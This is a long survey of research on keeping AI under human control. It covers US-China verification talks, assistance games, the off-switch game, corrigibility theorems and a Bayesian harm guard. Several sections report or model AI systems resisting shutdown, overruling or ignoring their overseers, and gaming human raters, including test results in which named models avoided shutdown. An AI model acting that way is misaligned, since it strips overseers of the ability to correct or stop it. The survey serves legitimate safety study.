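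Trump had changed his position, or at least his language, by the time he met Xi again, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump still opposed global regulation, which he said could hamper innovation. But the next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures (RIA Novosti, *Trump Reports Agreement with Xi Jinping on AI Safety Measures*, 2026).

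The one specific result Bessent gave was that the two leaders had agreed a human must be involved in any major military action. He said competition would not affect that agreement, and in the same interview he insisted that American labs keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had tightened its controls on AI chips, including Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad.

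Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either may develop AI. The alert channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but each side decides what to report. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The military agreement would be hard to check because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved the machine's recommendation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

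### What each side would have to check

Suppose the two states agreed to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. A training run with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and busy 40% of the time, performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A secret project with 10,000 such chips would need 900 days to do the same, or 450 days if better methods halved the computation needed for the same capability.

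To trust such a limit, each state would need to know several things about the other:

- How many advanced chips does it have, including those it makes itself and those it rents abroad?
- Are they training a new model or running existing ones for customers?
- Did each declared training run use the amount of computation that the developer reported?
- Have training methods improved so much that the limit is now too high?

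*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) groups methods by how much cooperation they require. A state can look for large data centres without permission, using satellite images and signs of heavy electricity use. It needs the other side's consent to inspect data centres and chip factories. The most demanding methods need special hardware, such as chips that report their location or what they are doing.

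Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to tell from outside what their chips are computing. Reinforcement learning, for example, can be hard to distinguish from serving customers, because in both cases the model spends much of its time generating answers.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to see whether the record explains the snapshots. They would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build a secret stock. Shavit presented this as a set of research problems to solve. The chips would have to resist tampering by a government that owns them and can take them apart.

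Inspections could also reveal commercial and military secrets, or let an inspector steal a model by copying it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as a central obstacle. They also know of few concrete proposals, apart from economic sanctions, for punishing a state that cheats.

American export policy may make it harder to count China's chips. When China buys chips from Nvidia, the United States can use the company's sales records to estimate roughly how many China has. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence because it was trying to build its own. The more it succeeds, the less the United States will be able to learn from those records.

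Verification need not be perfect, though, because inspectors only need to find a secret project before it gains a lead that its rival cannot close, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With the chip numbers above, they would have about two and a half years to find 10,000 hidden chips. They would have only three months to find 100,000, but the larger site is much easier to spot. Better training methods would shorten both periods, so an agreement that was safe when signed would later need a lower limit or stricter inspections.

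## Assistance games: machines that must learn what people want

A limit on computation would allow more time, but developers would still need a safer kind of system to build. Russell proposes a machine that plays an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, formally defines this game. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what people want from what they do. It is cooperative here because the human knows that the machine is trying to learn and can help it.

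The game has six parts:

- *S* is the set of possible states of the world.
- The human has one set of actions and the machine has another.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state once both have acted.
- θ describes the human's preferences, which only the human sees. The reward *R* depends on the state, both actions and θ, and it is the same for both players.
- *P*₀ gives the probability of each starting state and each θ. Both players know these probabilities, which are the machine's prior, or initial belief.
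- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At each step, the players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. The machine tries to satisfy the human's wants without adopting them as its own. If it notices that someone wants coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee.

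### Turning two players into one

Planning for two players who know different things is extremely hard in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify it by imagining a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. The coordinator tells the machine what to do next and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human knows θ and takes the action listed for it. This leaves a single decision-maker with incomplete information, a problem known as a partially observable Markov decision process.

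The human's actions provide evidence about θ. The coordinator multiplies the old probability of each θ by the probability that a human with that θ would have acted as she did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the machine can play optimally using only the current state and these updated probabilities, without storing the rest of the history.

The difficulty is the number of rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a human and a robot cooking together. At each step, each adds bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two possible recipes, there are 4² = 16 rules for the human, which combine with the robot's four actions to give 64 options. With ten recipes, there are more than four million options. In the paper's faster method, the planner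 decides how the robot would respond to each human action, then calculates the human's best action for each recipe directly. It therefore has to search through only the robot's four actions.

### When asking beats acting

In an example from the 2016 paper, a robot makes office supplies for a human. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

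| What the robot does | Average value to the human |
|---|---|
| Makes 90 of one item without asking | 45 |
| Makes 50 of each without asking | 50 |
| Asks which item she prefers and makes 90 of it | 67.5 |
| Knows θ exactly and makes the best choice | 67.8 |

If she answers "staples", θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. A staple is then worth 0.75 on average, so 90 of them are worth 67.5. The calculation for paperclips is the same.

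The question is therefore worth asking if it lowers her payoff by less than 17.5. A second question could add at most 0.3. If the robot already knew that θ was above 0.6, it would have no reason to ask, because it would make 90 paperclips whatever she said. A robot that is unsure and cannot ask does best by making 50 of each, a cautious choice that is worth exactly 50 to her whatever θ is. A machine can also benefit from what a person knows by letting her switch it off.

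The human also has a reason to teach. In the original version, she teaches by example, making two items herself before the robot starts. Suppose the robot makes 90 staples if she makes two staples, and 50 of each item if she makes one of each. A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot's 90 staples would be worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each item would be worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. A robot that assumed people always act as if they were alone would misinterpret her choice.

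### What the proof guarantees

If the machine can choose to do nothing, the possible pairs of policies include one in which the human acts alone. An optimal pair is at least as good as that one, so the human can expect to be at least as well off with the machine as without it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes this result as "non-negative value to humans", given certain assumptions about the machine's prior.

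This guarantee applies to the average over all the preferences in the prior. Asking raises that average from 50 to 67.5, but a human with θ = 0.49 who answers "staples" gets 45.9, less than she would have got from a robot that didn't ask. The guarantee also depends on the human following the coordinator's rule, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to do that.

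In his lecture slides *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell concludes: "The better the AI, the better the outcome!" That is true if the model of the human is right, but if it is wrong, a machine that solves the game better may do more harm.

### Real people are not the modelled human

In the original game, the human always chooses the best action. Malik and colleagues allow for mistakes. In one version, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the action's long-term value and β measures how rational the human is. If she has two actions and the *Q* of one is higher by 1, she chooses it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. The machine still has to know how her mistakes depend on her preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from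 a similar model, in which both players know how error-prone the human is and she can rank any two outcomes on a single scale, which real people often cannot do.

A machine with the wrong model of people may be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. If the person wants shape A, she must put her next block at the side. If she wants shape B, she can put it at the side or on top, because B needs one block in each place. A robot that assumes she is just building the shape she wants considers a block at the side twice as likely under A as under B. If it starts out 25% confident in A, a block at the side raises its confidence only to 40%. It then puts its own block on top, which completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot also completes B, so neither move gets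 her shape A.

A robot that expects her to teach would instead reason that if she had wanted B, she would have put the block on top, where it fits only B, so a block at the side must mean A. With this robot she can get either shape. But a person who wants B and carelessly puts her block at the side gets A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that expecting people to teach gives them more control even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

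People may also still be discovering what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who learn their preferences by trying things. An assistant that allowed for this learning helped all four kinds of imperfect learner, while one that ignored it could leave them worse off than with no assistant. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that estimates what a person remembers and chooses what to remind them of. Such refinements make the model of the human more realistic but the game harder to solve.

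### Preferences the machine has ruled out

More evidence does not help a machine whose prior excludes the truth. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, imagines a robot that is certain a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to its owner, who values it at 12 cents. As it watches her, it becomes increasingly confident that the value is 25 cents, the closest figure it considers possible. Eventually it stops asking for permission and pursues a fixed and mistaken objective, which is what the assistance game was meant to prevent.

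Russell's solution is to give every logically possible preference some probability. This is easy for the price of a paperclip, but people care about many things that designers would not think to list. In another of his examples, a robot helping with the climate turns the sky orange because nobody listed the sky's colour as a human concern. To avoid this, a machine would have to detect when the concerns in its model cannot explain someone's choices, and infer that something is missing. In 2019, Russell knew of no working example of such a machine.

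Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, doubt that this approach to AI safety will work. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) illustrates their objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI could be uncertain which colour humans prefer and still be disastrous.

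### Several people with different preferences

The proof also assumes that the human and the machine have the same reward, which is impossible if the machine serves two people who disagree. Suppose Ann and Ben share the office-supplies robot and both benefit from everything it makes. Ann cares only about paperclips, while Ben values a paperclip at 0.4 and a staple at 0.6.

| The robot makes | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Total |
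|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 90 | 36 | 126 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 staples | 0 | 54 | 54 |

A robot that maximises the total reward makes 90 paperclips. But if Ben pretends to care only about staples, making 50 of each appears to give the highest total, 100 compared with 90 for each of the other two options, so the robot does that. Exaggerating raises Ben's reward from 36 to 50, whereas a single human has no reason to mislead a machine that shares her reward.

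A robot that tried to help whoever was worse off would make 50 of each from the start. The mathematics cannot determine which rule is right, or whether one unit of value to Ann equals one unit to Ben. Russell also lists the preferences of evil people, and the wish to be better off than others, as unsolved problems. These are old problems in moral philosophy and economics, and any AI that serves more than one person will face them. They limit the proof to one person, but they are not a reason to prefer a machine with a fixed objective.

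There would also be many machines. In his 2024 talk, Russell said he expected them to cooperate rather than get in each other's way if they were all solving assistance games, but nobody had yet formulated and proved this.

### Preferences the machine can change

In the 2016 game, θ never changes. If it could, the robot might find it easier to change the human's preferences than to satisfy them. A human with θ = 0.5 gets at most 50 from the robot. If the robot persuaded her to care only about paperclips, it could make 90 of them and raise her reward to 90, though they would be worth only 45 by her old preferences. Forbidding all influence on preferences would not solve this, since a good teacher also changes what people want.

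*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences change from round to round, but only in a sequence that does not depend on what the players do. This covers a person whose tastes change on their own, but not one whom the machine has manipulated. The paper also proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

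### Solving the game only approximately

Ananthakrishnan, Russell and colleagues give the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. If the human and the assistant both follow them, their average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Halving any shortfall from that level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two players share a code from the start. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game unless RP = NP, a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory.

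A machine can reach 63% of the best result and still not be beneficial. In the office-supplies game, the best pair of policies earns 69.3, including the human's own two items, and 63% of that is 43.8. A robot that ignored her and made 50 of each would bring the total to 51.5. The 63% limit applies to the hardest games, though. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of much easier games, in which the robot can learn the goal from a single human action and then play optimally.

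### From about ten goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

Early experiments used games with around ten possible preferences. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In it, a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a plan that the assistant cannot see. Each correct change to a block earns both of them a point, and each incorrect change loses them a point.

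A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, learned to do almost nothing, apparently because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. Its best variant built only 7% of the house. It was rewarded only for its own blocks, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain by preventing the human from building.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the plan and the human's next actions. During training, a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to compare possible moves. The table shows how it performed with a simulated human, compared with assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of language model training.

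| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Human building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts what the human will do | 2% | 240 |
| Fine-tuned to imitate an expert assistant | 3% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

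This is good evidence that assistance games can work with far more goals than before. It is weaker evidence that they beat other training methods, because the fine-tuned assistant had learned from only nine sessions with an expert helper. The simulator also had the plan of every practice house and could score each move correctly, whereas nobody has a comparable record of what people want from life.

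*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models without further training. In its method, REVOIR, a language model lists possible meanings of a request and estimates how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a question and estimates how much they would improve the result. The assistant asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

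In a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often inferred that asking first had no advantage. But language models simulated the users and estimated the rewards, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work for real people.

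### Compared with training on human ratings

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This rewards answers people approve of, so a model can score well by fooling its raters. Laidlaw and colleagues add that training on single answers gives a model little incentive to ask what the user meant.

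In an assistance game, a rating is only evidence about the reward. Suppose a programming assistant writes code with a bug that the user doesn't notice. The assistant loses nothing by leaving the bug in if its reward is the user's approval, but it has a reason to find and fix the bug if its reward depends on tests that the user cannot see. Russell makes the same point about a machine powerful enough to force people to give it high ratings. The machine benefits from forcing them if the ratings are its reward, but if the ratings are evidence, force only destroys information that it needs.

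Someone still has to provide the true reward during training. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest giving a second language model a description of the user's task and letting it judge the result. This would reduce the incentive to deceive the user, but the assistant could still gain by deceiving the judge.

More reasoning does not seem to make up for the missing incentive to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased, and were worse than REVOIR at judging when a question would help.

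No frontier developer has announced a deployed model built as an assistance game. Russell said in 2024 that such systems were not ready to replace ChatGPT, and Laidlaw and colleagues left training language models this way to future work. REVOIR uses an ordinary language model. A company that switched to assistance games now would also have to spend time on an unproven method while its rivals kept improving one that already works.

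### Four questions about the proof

- **Which system does it cover?** It covers an ideal human and an ideal machine that play the game optimally together. It does not cover a neural network that has learned an approximate solution.
- **Which property does it establish?** On average over the prior, the human is at least as well off with the machine as without it.
- **On which assumptions?** The prior includes the human's true preferences, she behaves as the model predicts, and the machine serves only her and cannot change what she wants.
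- **How does anyone check those assumptions?** Researchers can test predictions of behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of real builders and found that the models based on near-optimal behaviour predicted people poorly. Checking θ is harder, because the evidence for it comes from human behaviour, and interpreting that behaviour already requires a model of how people act on their preferences.

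## The off-switch game: when a machine gains by letting itself be turned off

An off switch protects people from a machine's mistakes only if the machine leaves the switch alone, and a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a machine unsure what a person wants gains by letting her decide whether to switch it off, provided she always decides correctly. This is the best-known theorem in Russell's programme.

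Some language models have avoided shutdown in tests. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues with thirteen models. The models were solving maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad considers this weak evidence that models would resist a clear request, particularly when they could do serious harm.

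### The proof

Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth *u* to a person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the situation as a game of incomplete information, in which chance picks *u* and only the person knows the result. The machine knows how likely each value is, and it wants the best result for her. It has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth *u*.
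- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it act, which is worth *u*, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

The proof has three steps:

1. If the machine waits, a rational person lets it act when *u* is positive and switches it off when *u* is negative. She gets the larger of *u* and 0, written max(*u*, 0), so waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], where E is the average over the machine's beliefs.
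2. Whatever *u* is, max(*u*, 0) is at least *u* and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[*u*], the value of acting, and at least 0, the value of switching off.
3. So waiting is worth at least max(E[*u*], 0), the most the machine can achieve without her. If the machine thinks *u* might be positive and might be negative, waiting is strictly better.

Russell's example is an assistant that doesn't know how much its user, Alice, would like an expensive hotel. It considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

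In his slides, Russell adds a second theorem, that the robot is "provably beneficial". In this game it follows from the same proof. Because max(*u*, 0) is never negative, a rational Alice can never end up worse off than if the machine had been off.

To gain by asking, the machine must be uncertain, and Alice's decision must depend on *u*. If she decided by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only 5. Likewise, a machine would gain nothing from keeping a switch that only lightning could trip.

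### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose Alice decides wrongly with the same probability *p* whatever the hotel is worth to her. If she were always wrong, she would reject every good booking and approve every bad one, so asking her would be worth 0.4 × −20 = −8. Asking is therefore worth 18(1 − *p*) − 8*p* = 18 − 26*p*, which is more than 10 only if *p* is below 8/26, or about 31%.

The cutoff depends on what the machine already believes:

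| Believed value of the booking | Book without asking | Ask, if Alice is never wrong | Asking is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | never better |

In the bottom row, the machine is sure that Alice would like the hotel. Asking her cannot improve the result, and if there is any chance she would answer wrongly, ignoring her is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this conclusion in some cases. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

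The middle row is an example from Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. People lie about what they want, deceive themselves and send misleading signals for strategic reasons, so Neth expects advanced machines to allow for some chance of a misleading answer. If an error rate of 1.2% seems too high to expect, he points out that the cutoff is lower for a machine that is more confident about the booking. With an error rate of 2%, asking is worth 39.7, so the machine does better by booking at once. It could also ask and then decide for itself. But after a "no" there would still be about a 16% chance that Alice would like the hotel, with an average value of 45 if she would and an average loss of 5 if she would not. Booking would be worth 2.8 on average, so the machine would overrule her.

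The 1.2% cutoff assumes that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a terrible hotel as about a slightly disappointing one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which she makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. She lets the machine act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*u*/*b*)), where a larger *b* means a less reliable person. With *b* = 5, she is wrong 27% of the time when the stake is 5, but only 2% of the time when it is 20. In Neth's example, her average error rate would then be 6.3%, five times the cutoff, yet asking would be worth 40.2, slightly better than booking at once. But if a plan is too complicated for a person to see its dangers, she may be least reliable when the stakes are highest.

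*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders. If its model of the person giving them is right, the robot does better on average by working out her preferences and acting on them than by always obeying, unless her orders are always the best ones. As it learns her preferences, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are right.

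But in simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Including irrelevant things in the model made the robot more obedient and did much less harm. They therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience. In one version, the robot obeys the first ten orders, checks whether its model can account for them, and keeps obeying if the model can't.

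Neth also questions the decision theory behind the theorem. The proof assumes a machine that maximises average value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information, because the information could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, and a machine that knows it might update wrongly can have a reason to avoid evidence. Neth concludes that a proof needs strong assumptions to establish much, but real machines may not satisfy them. A machine that nearly always defers may be good enough for booking hotels, but a single exception could be disastrous if its action is irreversible.

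### A machine that has finished learning

The uncertainty that makes a machine defer may be temporary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Problem of Fully Updated Deference* describes a machine that learns about human values until no further evidence is worth collecting, and then has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and act later.

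Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the machine can learn only from the person's decision. Suppose instead that the assistant could disable its switch, study Alice until it knew *u*, and book only if *u* was positive. That plan would be worth 18, the same as asking an Alice who is never wrong. If she were wrong 10% of the time, asking her would be worth only 15.4, so the assistant would do better to disable the switch.

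If the machine learns the right value, Alice benefits from this too. The danger is a machine that becomes confident of the wrong value. Russell and the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this possibility in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell made three points:

- "Keep observing" is itself an action, so the machine should ask permission for it unless it is certain to be harmless.
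- A machine can become certain of something false only if its initial beliefs gave the truth no chance at all.
- If those beliefs excluded people's true preferences but included a version 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule that people can currently write down to settle on values far from human ones.

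Russell's first point holds if the person never makes mistakes, but the 15.4 in the example shows how it fails if she does. His third point measures the difference by the value people lose, so it is true by definition. It is harder to show that a small gap in a machine's beliefs causes only a small loss, because a machine that overlooks a single human concern could do great damage.

Yudkowsky's prediction about learning rules is also unproven. The two men disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Designers cannot avoid the problem by making the machine believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about human values, because such a machine would also have no reason to let people decide.

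Competition could make overconfidence more likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine is less valuable to its user when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, especially if it has many options. A developer in a hurry therefore has a commercial reason to build a confident machine, which is the kind most likely to ignore the off switch.

### An error the machine cannot see

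*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to obey. In its example, a safe action is worth 1 to a person, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is right. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, in which case the machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

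The faulty machine prefers the risky action in both cases, so it ignores an order to shut down. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and the action is worth −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so on average the person would be better off without the machine, whatever orders she gave.

Programmers could instead make the machine obey the switch automatically. Its operator could then order the safe action and switch the machine off if it disobeyed, which would be worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine might find a way around the switch. Programmers could also reward the machine for shutting down, but a large reward would make it shut down even when it was working properly. A reward just large enough to make it indifferent would fail if avoiding the switch brought even a tiny benefit.

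Carey's objection is stronger than the point about human error, because people need an off switch most when the machine's design is faulty. The test that Milli and colleagues suggest would miss some of these faults. Carey describes a machine that cannot tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the test, but then always takes the bad action. He would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the machine is faulty.

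### When the machine knows more than the person

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side information the other lacks. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is the old version or the new one, and the machine knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

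| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the person should approve only if she has the new system. This gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The machine does better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best machine sometimes acts without asking the person, and this benefits her even though she is perfectly rational.

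Giving her more information can make the machine ask less. In a variant with three versions of the system, if she sees only the first digit of the version number, the best machine always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the best machine runs one kind of code without asking, for an average payoff of 1.33, while always asking would average only 1.17.

In the first example, the machine could tell her which code it has. She would then always decide correctly, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But a small increase in how much it can pass on can lead it to defer less. A very capable system might know far more than it could explain to a person, and she would then find it hardest to tell a helpful exception to deferring from a dangerous one.

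### Making obedience a separate goal

A machine is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The standard definition comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. In Carey's summary, a corrigible machine shuts down when told to, has no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown, and builds other machines only if they also obey shutdown commands.

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that machines meeting some apparently harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown, even when they must give something up to do so. One condition, Thorstad explains, is that the machine has no preference about whether it interferes with the button, only about what happens afterwards. It therefore stops anyone from pressing the button if it expects a better result with the button unpressed, and presses the button itself if it expects a worse one.

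Designers can avoid this by making the machine care about the switch directly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. It waits for permission. Waiting scores 1, while acting or switching itself off without permission scores −1.
2. It keeps the off switch working.
3. It tells the truth.
4. It avoids irreversible effects.
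5. It does its task well.

The machine multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the task score can range from −10 to 10 and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Acting without permission lowers the total by 2 × 43 = 86. The largest improvements in truthfulness, irreversible effects and the task would add only 44 + 21 + 20 = 85. The switch score cannot improve, because waiting already gives it its maximum, so the machine always waits.

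This works even if the machine is certain what people want, so it avoids the problem of fully updated deference. But it can make results worse. A machine that believes the hotel is worth 5 to 15 still asks Alice, and if she is wrong 10% of the time, the average result is 9 instead of 10. Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem can impose a high "safety tax" of this kind, which makes it important to know how likely machines are to resist shutdown.

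Obedience doesn't guarantee a good result either. Nayebi proves that a machine can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa. To prove that people benefit on average, he assumes that the overseer rejects every proposal she should expect to do more harm than switching the machine off. He also assumes that having the machine off does no harm on average.

A real machine would have to learn the five scores from data. Nayebi proves a limit on how often such a machine would fail, but the limit depends on the largest error in any possible situation, not the average error. With the weights above, and assuming perfect planning, the weighted total would have to be correct to within about 0.001 in every situation to guarantee a failure rate below 1%. Larger gaps between the weights would allow larger errors, but no set of tests can cover every situation.

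The extension to many steps is weaker. The theorem requires that future rewards never outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule now, and its conditions can hold only if the machine values a reward one step ahead at less than a ninth of an immediate one. The upper bound on the chance of failure grows at least ninefold with each extra step, so it quickly becomes useless as tasks get longer.

Turing's limit on checking arbitrary programs applies here too, for example to a machine that an attacker has modified. But Nayebi proves that it is feasible to check a machine over a limited number of steps without revealing the developer's secrets. That could help competing developers check each other's systems.

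The four questions about a proof have different answers for the two single-step theorems:

| | Off-switch theorem | Nayebi's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Which system does it cover? | An ideal machine making one decision | An ideal machine that maximises the five weighted scores in one decision |
| Which property does it establish? | Waiting is at least as good for the person as the machine's other options | The machine waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working |
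| On which assumptions? | The person always decides correctly, the machine knows this, and it has no other way to learn what she wants | The scores measure what they should, and the gaps between the weights are large enough |
| How does anyone check those assumptions? | Researchers can count how often people approve plans they later regret, but regret is only indirect evidence of *u* | Developers can calculate the gaps exactly, but can test the scores only in a sample of situations |

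## Bengio's cautious predictor: putting a bound on the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and winner of the 2018 Turing Award, wants to prove an upper limit on the probability that a given action will cause harm. A safeguard could then block every action whose limit is too high, even if the machine proposing it has the wrong goals.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee. Each member has a different theory of the world, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overlook a danger that only the right member sees. But the most worried member's estimate of the danger is always at least as high as the right member's. A large committee nearly always includes someone who expects disaster, though, so the guard has to decide which members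 to take seriously.

It does this with Bayesian probability. A theory's prior is its probability before the guard uses the evidence, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. To get the posteriors, the guard multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that theory and rescales the results so they sum to 1, as in an assistance game.

Suppose an AI agent that runs a chemical plant wants to heat a reactor, and a pressure test has just given a normal result. The guard considers three theories, with made-up numbers:

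| Theory | Prior | Chance of a normal test | Posterior | Chance that heating causes a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the cooling works | 40% | 90% | 72% | 0% |
| B: the cooling is weak | 40% | 30% | 24% | 2% |
| C: a valve is stuck | 20% | 10% | 4% | 50% |

The average chance of a leak, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.24 × 2% + 0.04 × 50%, or about 2.5%. If the risk limit is 5%, a guard that uses this average allows the heating. A cautious guard uses C, the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. C predicts a 50% chance of a leak, so the guard blocks the heating.

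More evidence can change the guard's decision. A second normal test would reduce C's posterior to about 0.6%. If the guard ignored theories with posteriors below 1%, it would then use B's estimate of 2% and allow the heating.

### Why the true theory stays plausible

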